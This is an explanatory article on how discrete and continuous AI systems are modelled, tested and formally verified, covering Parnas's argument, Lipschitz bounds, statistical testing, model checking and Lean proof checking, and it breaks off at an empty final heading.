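# Discrete and continuous AI systems: how they are checked, how they fail and how they are controlled

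## What discrete and continuous mean for an AI system

AI systems work with two kinds of quantity, discrete and continuous. Discrete quantities take separate, countable values. In chess, for example, a piece stands on one square or another, and no legal position lies between them. Continuous quantities vary smoothly. When a robot arm's elbow joint moves from 30 to 40 degrees, it passes through every angle in between. Most AI systems in everyday use combine the two.

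The distinction matters because people check discrete and continuous systems with different mathematics. When the states are countable, a computer can in principle go through them one at a time, though there may be far too many to finish. Nobody can list all the values of a smooth quantity, so engineers use equations to reason about it. The two kinds of system also tend to fail differently, and people need different ways to stop them.

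A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. In chess, the state is the arrangement of the pieces plus a few facts the board does not show, such as whose turn it is and whether each side may still castle. For a robot arm, it is the angle and speed of every joint. A discrete system is one that people model with separate, countable states, and it changes in jumps. A continuous system is one that people model with smoothly varying quantities, usually with differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change.

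### Four scales

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), the field's standard textbook, called an environment discrete if it has a limited number of distinct, clearly defined observations and actions. A later edition, quoted in Alex's Notes, applies the distinction to the state of the environment, the handling of time, and the agent's observations and actions. A system can be discrete in one of these respects and continuous in another.

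A feature of the state is discrete if its possible values are finite or countable, and continuous if its value can be any real number. *Designing Agents*, part of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the example of a delivery robot. Which room the robot is in and whether it is carrying a particular item are discrete features, while its distance to the wall is continuous.

Time is discrete when only finitely many steps separate any two moments, so that each moment has a next one (except perhaps the last). In continuous time there is no next moment, because there is always another moment between any two. Discrete steps need not be equally long, and sometimes only their order matters. In the "Time" passage of his textbook *Planning Algorithms*, Steven LaValle contrasts driving a car as fast as possible through an obstacle course with solving a Rubik's cube, where the moves must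 be in the right order but their timing doesn't matter.

Actions are discrete if the system picks from a list of distinct options, and continuous if it sets a value that can fall anywhere in a range, such as a steering angle of 3.7 degrees. Observations can also be discrete, like an error message, or continuous, like a temperature.

The table below places six systems on these scales, including a symbolic planner and a coding agent. A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from starting facts ("the box is in room A") to goal facts ("the box is in room B"). A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results.

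| System | State | Time | Actions | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program | Discrete: pieces, side to move | Discrete: turns | Discrete: legal moves | Discrete: the board |
| Symbolic planner | Discrete: facts, true or false | Discrete: order of steps | Discrete: a fixed list | Discrete: facts |
| Coding agent | Discrete: files, running programs | Discrete: one command after another | Discrete: text | Discrete: text |
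| Thermostat | Mixed: room temperature, heater on or off | Continuous | Discrete: on or off | Continuous: temperature |
| Robot arm | Continuous: joint angles and speeds | Continuous | Continuous: motor torques | Continuous: angles, forces |
| Driverless car | Mixed: position and speed, but also gear and traffic lights | Continuous | Mixed: steering and braking, but also indicators | Mostly continuous: distances, brightness |

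Some of these entries are arguable. Russell and Norvig list chess with a clock as discrete, although the clock runs continuously. A coding agent's commands can time out, and its language model computes with continuous numbers even though it reads and writes text. The thermostat is probably the simplest everyday example of what engineers call a hybrid system, which mixes both kinds. The temperature changes continuously, while the heater switches between two modes.

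Software can be discrete or continuous. Russell and Norvig classify medical diagnosis and image analysis as continuous, along with a part-picking robot, but they classify an interactive English tutor as discrete.

### The label belongs to a model

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the classic account of discrete-state machines, which "move by sudden jumps or clicks from one quite definite state to another."

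Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so it has three positions, q1, q2 and q3. With the lever off, the wheel moves from q1 to q2 to q3 and back to q1. With the lever on, it stays where it is. A lamp lights only in q3. This describes the machine completely, and anyone who knows the present position and the future settings of the lever can work out every later state. Small errors in measuring the starting position do not spoil the prediction. A digital computer can be described in the same way, but it has far more states. Turing put the number for the computer then running at Manchester at about 2^165,000, which has roughly 50,000 digits.

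Turing added that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist: "Everything really moves continuously." The wheel has to turn through all the angles between one click and the next. A light switch also passes through intermediate positions, but for most purposes people can forget about them and accept the "convenient fiction" that the switch is always definitely on or definitely off.

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann pointed out that relays and vacuum tubes, the switches in computers of that era, are complicated continuous devices that give an all-or-none response only under particular conditions. They count as all-or-none because engineers normally run them under those conditions. Von Neumann conceded that this definition depends on context and intention, and saw no way to avoid that. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985)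 makes the same idea part of the definition of a digital system, which engineers design so that its behaviour between stable states is not significant.

People can also treat something continuous as discrete. Russell and Norvig give taxi driving as an example of a continuous environment, since speeds and locations vary smoothly. But rl-csuite's *Taxi*, an exercise for learning algorithms, puts the taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with 500 possible observations: 25 places for the taxi, times 5 for the passenger (four coloured squares or inside the taxi), times 4 destinations. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that even real taxi driving is discrete at a fine enough grain, because the camera delivers separate pixel values, but that a sensible program would work at a coarser level, where the road is continuous again.

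The same activity can be continuous, then discrete, then continuous again, depending on how closely one looks and why. "Discrete" and "continuous" describe a model of a system, and people choose the model for a purpose. A model used to test whether an algorithm can learn to collect a passenger before driving to the destination can leave out tyre friction, but a model used to design the brakes must include it. *Designing Agents* makes the general point that there is usually no best model of the world independent of what the agent will do with it. Some models still suit a given purpose better than others, and a grid that works well for planning routes is a poor model for designing brakes.

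Digital computers are discrete machines, but they run the controllers of continuous ones by using two approximations. The first is rounding. In von Neumann's example, a machine that handles 10-digit numbers multiplies two of them, gets a 20-digit product and has to drop the last 10 digits. Engineers can usually treat the resulting error as random, although it isn't, because it varies so irregularly. Reducing the error by going from 10 digits to 11 takes only about 10 per cent more machine, whereas in a device that represents numbers by currents or rotating disks, each further digit of precision is harder to get than the last.

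The other approximation concerns time. Oded Maler's *A Unified Approach for Studying Discrete and Continuous Dynamical Systems* distinguishes the theoretical model of a continuous system, in which time runs through all the non-negative real numbers, from the model used for computation, in which time advances in equal steps. If a car's controller reads its sensors 100 times a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 centimetres between readings, and the controller gets no new information during that time. To apply a proof about the smooth equations to the program that approximates them, someone must also show that the rounding and the gaps are small enough to be harmless.

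### Checking an answer and verifying a system

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. Its chief architect, Leo de Moura, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The AI then proved that the translated version meets this specification: for any data smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing the data returns exactly the original.

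One could also compress a single file, decompress it and compare the result with the original. This is output checking, which means deciding whether one particular answer is correct, and it applies only to that file. The theorem is an example of system verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification in every case the model allows. The proof covers only the properties in the specification. For example, a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would meet this specification but save no space.

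A specification can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written proofs, shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Those four numbers are a counterexample, a specific input or run that breaks the specification. Lean still accepts the two lines because they only make a statement and do not claim to prove it.

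A certificate is a mathematical object that establishes a property and is easier to check than to find. The clearest case is a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes this as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that users trust the kernel and so need not trust the proofs it checks, whoever or whatever wrote them.

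The largest demonstration so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge found the proof with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and on paper it would be far too long for any human to check. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

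A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Experts had vetted that wording beforehand. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker, nanoda, checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

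The Riemann hypothesis is therefore settled, but nobody has verified Claude. The checks covered only the proof, and would have given the same result if a person had written it. They guarantee nothing about what Claude writes next. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why a checked proof does not make an unchecked one from the same source certain. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three that did not. Xena counts around 38 theorems, out of roughly 290 with code, where the code does not state the paper's main result.

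This certainty also depends on the checker being correct. In July 2026, Paulson reported in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, had exploited a bug to pass Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught such an error after the kernel missed it, although a bug in one checker is usually thought unlikely to be present in another.

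The better answer is to verify the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how one verified checker, con-leche, was developed in the months before the Riemann proof. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof. Proving this about con-leche is system verification, and it was feasible because a checker is a program with a precise specification. No comparable specification exists for everything a language model might write.

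### A warehouse robot

In mathematics the model and the subject are more or less the same thing, but a model of a moving machine can differ from the machine itself. In an invented example, a warehouse robot works on a floor of 10 by 10 cells, each 1 metre square. Its top speed is 2 metres per second. Braking slows it by 2 metres per second every second, and the brakes begin to act 0.1 seconds after its sensors detect an obstacle.

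A discrete model is the natural choice for planning routes. The robot's position is one of 100 cells, and at each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Shelves fill some of the cells, and the specification is that the robot never enters an occupied cell. Checking one route is easy, because it only requires confirming that every cell on the route is free and is either next to the previous cell or the same as it. Verifying the planner is harder, because it requires proving that the planner never produces a bad route, whatever the starting point, destination or arrangement of shelves. A single combination of these that led to a bad route would be a counterexample.

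To work out the robot's stopping distance, position and speed have to be treated as continuous. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot travels 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres in the 0.1 seconds before the brakes act. Braking from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 4/4 = 1 metre for a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The robot therefore needs 1.2 metres to stop, which is more than the length of a cell.

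In the grid model, a robot that waits stays in its cell. On the warehouse floor, if a box falls into the next cell just as the robot reaches the edge of that cell at full speed, the robot will hit it. This can happen even when someone has correctly proved that the planner always waits when the next cell is occupied. Requiring two free cells ahead at top speed would leave enough room to stop, but nobody could work out that rule from the grid alone, because the grid doesn't include speed or braking.

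## What a test says about cases that were not tested

The warehouse robot can travel at any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second, so engineers cannot measure its stopping distance at every speed. An engineer who measures it at 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second will still expect the distance at 1.05 to be close to both results. The same expectation can fail for software. A program that handles the inputs 1,000 and 1,002 correctly may crash on 1,001 because a programmer wrote a faulty separate rule for that number.

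Parnas based an argument on this contrast in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He wanted to explain why software is less reliable than the products of older branches of engineering, even when very competent people write it.

### Parnas's argument

If continuous functions describe a system, small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs, so it can contain "no hidden surprises". Engineers have to keep each component within its normal operating range, and they use tests to confirm that it stays there. They can then rely on the mathematics of continuous functions for the cases between the tests.

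Discrete systems don't offer this, but before computers they had so few states that engineers could try them all. A controller with 10 on-off switches has 2^10 = 1,024 states, which a technician could work through by hand. Engineers could handle many mixed systems by combining the two methods. In a circuit with a few diodes, for example, each diode has a small number of operating states, and continuous mathematics describes the circuit within each combination of states.

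Computer hardware looks like an exception, since it has an enormous number of states, yet its design errors are rare. Parnas's explanation is that manufacturers build a computer out of many copies of very small circuits and can test each circuit exhaustively. The design errors that do occur are usually in the parts that don't repeat.

Software has none of these advantages, because its behaviour is not continuous, its parts seldom repeat, and it has orders of magnitude more states than the non-repeating parts of the hardware. A successful test therefore gives little reason to expect that the software will work in a similar case, and nobody can test every case. Parnas considered this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

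### A limit on how fast the output changes

To use the first step, engineers need to know how small a "correspondingly small" change is. A Lipschitz bound gives the number. A function f has the Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit on worst-case gain, the most that a function can amplify a change in its input.

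The robot's stopping distance at speed v is 0.1v + v²/4 metres. This rises most steeply at the top speed of 2 metres per second, where its slope is 0.1 + 2/2 = 1.1, so L is 1.1. Suppose engineers measure the stopping distance at 21 speeds, from 0 to 2 metres per second in steps of 0.1. Any speed in this range, even an untested one, is then within 0.05 metres per second of a tested speed, so its stopping distance differs from the one measured there by at most 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055 metres, or 5.5 centimetres.

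The guarantee depends on the slope bound as well as continuity, because a continuous curve can pass through all 21 measurements and still have a spike a metre high between two of them. Such a spike would need a slope of at least 20, which the bound of 1.1 rules out. The bound came from the braking equation. No number of tests could have established it, because measurements can only show that the slope is at least a certain value somewhere, and it could be steeper elsewhere. If a wet patch makes the brakes behave differently, the equation no longer describes the robot and the guarantee no longer holds.

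The method also needs far more tests when many inputs vary at once. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and engineers place their tests 0.1 apart, at the centres of equal cells, they need 10 tests for one input, 100 for two and 10^12 for twelve. A robot arm with six joints has twelve inputs, because its state consists of six angles and six speeds. At 1,000 tests a second, 10^12 tests would take about 32 years. Halving the spacing would multiply the number of tests by 2^12, or 4,096. Doubling L would have the same effect if the engineers wanted to keep the same accuracy. For a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, a grid with the original spacing would have 10^3,072 points.

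### Continuous systems with surprises

Most neural networks satisfy Parnas's condition in principle. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has some Lipschitz bound, unless it contains attention layers, which let language models relate each word to the others. After ordinary training, however, nobody knows the smallest valid bound. The quick way to get a valid bound is to multiply the bounds of the separate layers. If each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the product is 2^50, or about 10^15, which is usually far too high an estimate to be useful.

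Some of the sensitivity is real, though. Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to make a network make a mistake. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered pixel values by at most 1.6 per cent of their full range. In 38 per cent of their image pairs, this made Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, report a different object that the researchers had chosen and deny that the original was there. The researchers had full access to the model and did not require the changes to survive image compression, so the result is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of the danger of a practical attack.

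A classifier computes a score for each possible label and reports the label with the highest score. The scores vary continuously, but the label changes abruptly when one score overtakes another. The label therefore can't have a Lipschitz bound unless it is the same for every input. The scores can have one, and some proofs of robustness start from a bound on the scores.

Forcing a network to have a small bound can reduce its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a language model of 145 million parameters with modified attention layers. With a bound below 10, the model correctly predicted 21 per cent of the tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model (a token is one item from the fixed list of symbols that a language model reads and writes). Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required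 a bound of 10^264. A bound that large guarantees nothing in practice, since it would allow an input change of 10^-100 to alter the output by 10^164.

A huge bound doesn't prove that a model is unstable. In one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the 10^264 bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the first model stayed far from its theoretical worst case. Finding the exact limit is computationally hard, so researchers use looser bounds. Results were better for a smaller image classifier, where a version with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate on unaltered pictures as one with a bound of about 7,619, and kept more of its accuracy as Newhouse and colleagues made larger adversarial changes.

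Physical contact causes a different problem, because a small change in a robot's path can abruptly change its motion. If the warehouse robot clears a shelf by a millimetre, it carries on, but if its path is two millimetres closer, it clips the corner and swings round. In the usual rigid-body model, its speed jumps at impact, so no Lipschitz bound exists. A more detailed model would show the bumper deforming continuously over a few milliseconds, but the change would be so steep that the bound would be too large to be of much use.

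Parnas's treatment of diodes suggests listing the possible combinations of touching surfaces and analysing each one separately. This works well for a wheel, which is either on the ground or off it, but a robot hand with 20 possible points of contact has 2^20 combinations, more than a million. The sharp contrast between predictable machines and unpredictable software therefore holds for machines that stay within a smooth operating range, but many robots have to leave that range to do their work.

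### Logic in place of continuity

The contrast has also weakened on the discrete side, because some methods can cover cases that were not tested. Parnas named logic as a possible substitute for continuous mathematics, because it can deal with functions that jump. For example, a program that returns the larger of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. A proof needs two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first; otherwise it returns the second. Both results are correct. The proof covers every pair in a case because the program follows the same instructions for all of them, so it doesn't need nearby inputs to have nearby outputs. Exhaustive state search, in which a computer goes through the states, is another way to cover discrete cases.

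The proofs that Parnas had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2023, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that traditional verification methods already had trouble scaling to ordinary software of up to several thousand lines. The proof for the zlib compression library shows how much AI has changed this.

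Parnas's second objection was that the specification might be wrong, or that nobody might be able to write one. Better provers don't solve either problem. For missile defence, the designers would have had to specify how to tell warheads from decoys without knowing what either would look like. Bensalem and colleagues see a similar problem in machine learning, where engineers often train a model because they cannot program the function they want.

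### Random tests and the rule of three

Statistical testing requires neither continuity nor a proof. Testers draw cases at random from the situations that the system will meet in use, and count the failures. If the system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

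because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This is the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 300 clean tests support a claim of less than 1 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the number of input variables, so 300 random tests support the same claim for the robot arm, with its 12 state variables, as for a device with two. The grid needed 10^12 tests for the arm. But the claim from random tests is weaker, because 300 clean tests are compatible with failure in nearly one case in 100 and don't show which cases would fail, while the grid and a Lipschitz bound limit the output in every case.

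*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" in a limit on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above that limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe.

The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. US traffic in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had covered about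 1.3 million miles at the time.

Other claims need far more driving, or far less, as the distances calculated by Kalra and Paddock show:

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no worse than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
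| Rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The last row assumes that the cars are 20 per cent better and that the testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The top row requires the fewest miles because it allows for no failures. A single death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can estimate their rate much sooner, but a low crash rate doesn't by itself establish a low death rate.

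### When conditions change

All these figures assume that future driving will resemble the test. The car and the mix of roads, weather and traffic have to stay the same, and each mile has to be an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Suppose the warehouse robot fails on one trip in 10 over shiny floors and never on dull ones. In a warehouse where 1 per cent of trips cross a shiny floor, it fails on one trip in 1,000. In a warehouse with shiny floors throughout, the same robot fails a hundred times as often.

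On a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that every software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. This objection applies to Waymo, Google's former car project, which has since driven on the scale of the calculation but with changing versions of its software. Strigini (2025), in a reply with the same title, agreed that the assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best-case check. If a company's mileage would be too small even if nothing changed, the mileage alone cannot support its claim.

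Few engineers would rely on mileage alone, and other evidence can greatly change how many test miles they need. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine such evidence with road tests. Suppose engineers are already 90 per cent sure, from a car's design and from simulations, that its fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, they need only about 69 million fatality-free miles to make it 95 per cent probable that the car is no worse than human drivers. If they start out 10 per cent sure, they need about 480 million. The method shows how the required mileage depends on the engineers' initial confidence, but that confidence still has to be justified.

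The assumption that tests are independent is also doubtful. A safety monitor that decides several times a second whether to brake sees almost the same scene each time, so 1,000 correct decisions on one empty road provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the assumption "only approximate, at best" for such decisions. They also found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if their records of failures don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards, even when they try to use those records cautiously.

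An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in testing. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial changes to an image take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A vision system could therefore pass tests on a million randomly chosen ordinary pictures, which would put its failure rate on such pictures below 3 in a million, and still fail whenever an attacker altered the picture.

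## Checking a discrete system by searching its states

If a system can reach only finitely many states, a computer can examine all of them instead of testing a sample of cases. Computer scientists call this model checking. It either proves that a particular failure cannot happen in the model or produces an example of it happening.

### States, steps and properties

A transition system is a model with a set of states, one or more starting states, and steps from one state to another. For example, one corridor in the warehouse is three cells long. Robot A starts in cell 1 and robot B in cell 3, so the starting state is the pair (1, 3). In each step, each robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell that was free when the step began.

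An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. The engineers in this example want "A and B are in different cells" to be an invariant.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time. G p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and F p means that p is true now or at some later moment. A safety property requires that something never happens, as in G(A and B are in different cells), which forbids A and B from sharing a cell. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, as in F(A reaches cell 3). A formula can combine the two operators. For example, G(order placed → F order delivered) means that a delivery eventually follows every order.

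A collision breaks the safety property whatever happens afterwards, so a counterexample is a finite run that ends in the collision. A counterexample to the liveness property has to be an infinite run, because after any finite run A might still reach cell 3. If a finite system violates the liveness property, at least one counterexample ends in a loop that the robots repeat for ever. Specifications usually need both kinds of property, because robots that never moved would satisfy the safety property without delivering anything.

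### The search

To check a safety property, the basic algorithm keeps a list of the states it has seen and a queue of the states it has yet to examine.

1. Put the starting states on the list and in the queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue. If it breaks the property, stop and report the run that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that one step can lead to. Add the new ones to the list and the queue, and record which state each came from.
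4. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Each state enters the queue at most once, so the search must finish. If the queue empties without a violation, the algorithm has examined every reachable state, which proves that none of them is a violation.

In the corridor, the search begins at (1, 3). Each robot can wait or move to cell 2, so one step can lead to (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 2) or (2, 2). In (2, 2), the robots have collided. The counterexample trace is (1, 3), (2, 2), in which both robots found the middle cell free and moved into it.

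Suppose the engineers now let only one robot move at a time. From (1, 3), the robots can reach (2, 3) or (1, 2). In either of those states, the robot in the middle can only wait or go back, and it blocks the other robot. The search ends after three states and proves that the robots never collide. It also shows that A can never reach cell 3, so the new rule satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property.

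### State explosion

On the full floor of 100 cells, the same search soon becomes impractical as robots are added. If we ignore the shelves, one robot has 100 possible positions. Two robots have 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible arrangements, because they can't share a cell. Five have about 9 billion, and a computer that examined a billion states a second would check them all in about 9 seconds. Ten have about 6.3 × 10^19, which would take the same computer about 2,000 years.

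This growth is called state explosion. Each additional robot multiplies the number of states by nearly 100, and recording other details multiplies it further. If the model also recorded ten battery levels for each of ten robots, it would have 10^10 times as many states.

Some states may be redundant. If the ten robots are interchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing that matters, so the number of arrangements to check falls by a factor of 10!, or about 3.6 million. That leaves 17 trillion, which take less than five hours to check. This reduction isn't available when the robots have different jobs.

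### Reasoning about many states at once

A short formula can describe a huge set of states. For example, "Robot A is in the left half of the warehouse" covers half of all arrangements, wherever the other nine robots are. Symbolic search runs the algorithm above on formulas. It starts with a formula for the starting states, computes a formula for the states reachable in one more step, joins the two with "or", and repeats until a step adds no new states. In 1990, Burch and colleagues used this method to check a model of a circuit with more than 10^20 states. The method works well when the reachable states form a regular pattern, but otherwise the formulas can become too large to store.

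Another approach is to write the question as a formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. For ten robots, 100 cells and 21 times (the start and 20 steps), one variable could stand for each statement of the form "robot r is in cell c at time t", which makes 10 × 100 × 21 = 21,000 variables. The formula requires that the robots start in their places, that every move is legal, and that two robots collide at some point. A solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the robots cannot collide within 20 steps, though they might at step 21. When a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, the solver finds the cause and adds a condition that excludes every other choice with the same flaw, so it doesn't try all 2^21,000 combinations. This is often fast, but no known method is fast on every formula.

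An inductive invariant covers runs of any length. It is a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false, provided it was true before the step. Suppose that each cell of the warehouse has at most one owner, and that the robots act one at a time under these rules:

- **Reserve:** a robot may become the owner of a neighbouring cell that has no owner.
- **Move:** a robot may move into a neighbouring cell that it owns.
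- **Release:** a robot may give up any cell it owns except the one it is in.

The invariant is that every robot owns the cell it is in. The robots start in different cells and each owns its own, so the invariant is true at the start. Reserving a cell cannot break it, because robots can reserve only cells without an owner, and every occupied cell has one. Moving cannot break it, because a robot already owns the cell it enters. Releasing a cell cannot break it, because a robot releases only cells it is not in, and no other robot can be in a cell that this robot owns. Two robots in one cell would both have to own it, but a cell has only one owner, so the robots never collide.

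This proof takes a few lines and holds for any number of robots. The difficult part is finding the right statement. "No two robots share a cell" is true in every reachable state, but it isn't inductive, because it allows a state in which A owns the cell where B is standing, and from there A could move in and hit B. That state can never arise, but a proof needs the stronger statement about ownership to exclude it.

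The proof also depends on robots reserving a cell in a single step, as they do in the model. If real robots first check whether a cell is free and then claim it by radio, two of them can claim the same cell, much as A and B did in the corridor.

### Checking a plan and finding one

Planners usually work from a description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the facts that are true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and the available actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

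VAL, the standard program for checking such plans, goes through the actions in order. Before "load", it checks that the truck and the package are both in Paris. It then deletes the fact that the package is in Paris, adds the fact that the package is in the truck, and goes on to "drive". If an action's conditions are not met, the plan is invalid. After the last action, VAL checks that the package is in London. The longest plan Corrêa and colleagues report, written by the language model GPT-5, has 1,729 steps, so checking it takes 1,729 such updates and one check of the goal. Language models now rival specialised planners on these tasks but can still produce invalid plans, which VAL filters out.

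Finding a plan can be far harder. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for standard propositional planning, in which every fact is either true or false. This means that a computer can answer the question using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the task's description, and that the question is as hard as any other with that property. Nobody knows an algorithm that answers it in a moderate amount of time for every task, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

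One reason is that the shortest plan can be very long. Suppose that n facts are all false at the start and must all be true at the end. Each fact has one action that makes it true, but the action requires all the earlier facts to be true and makes them false. The facts then behave like the digits of a binary counter, and the shortest plan has 2^n − 1 steps, or about a billion for 30 facts. Checking a plan of that length takes a long time even if each step is quick to check. If a planner reports that no plan exists, VAL has no plan to check. Confirming that report requires an exhaustive search or a certificate, such as an invariant that excludes the goal.

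### How a proof kernel works

Lean's kernel also checks one step at a time. A proof is an expression that the kernel can check against the statement it is supposed to prove. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a proof applies this function to another expression, the kernel checks that the other expression is a proof of P before accepting the result as a proof of Q. It checks the whole proof this way, using a fixed set of rules.

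The kernel bug behind the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture was a missing check on one complicated kind of data type. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notice that came with the fix, warned that a malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of "False" accepted. Every statement follows from a false one, so such a program could then prove anything.

Nanoda, the independent checker, also accepted the false proof, but because of an unrelated bug, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. This makes the case for independent checkers stronger than it first appeared, provided that people keep them up to date. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, now lists ones written in Rust, Haskell, C# and several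 other languages.

### Why some questions have no general method

The search algorithm is certain to finish only when the number of states is finite. A program that can use unlimited memory has infinitely many states, even though each of them is discrete. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will eventually stop. This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

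Suppose a program H could always determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H returns yes, D runs for ever. If H returns no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H returns that it stops, and stops if H returns that it runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

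Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the search would always finish. But 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^137,000,000,000 possible states, which is far too many to search in practice.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still settle particular cases. For instance, a short program can search through whole numbers and stop only if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Because Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, we know this program will never stop. A general-purpose verification tool has no such proof to use for most programs, so it will sometimes run out of time, give up or get the answer wrong.

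### The 2026 software verification competition

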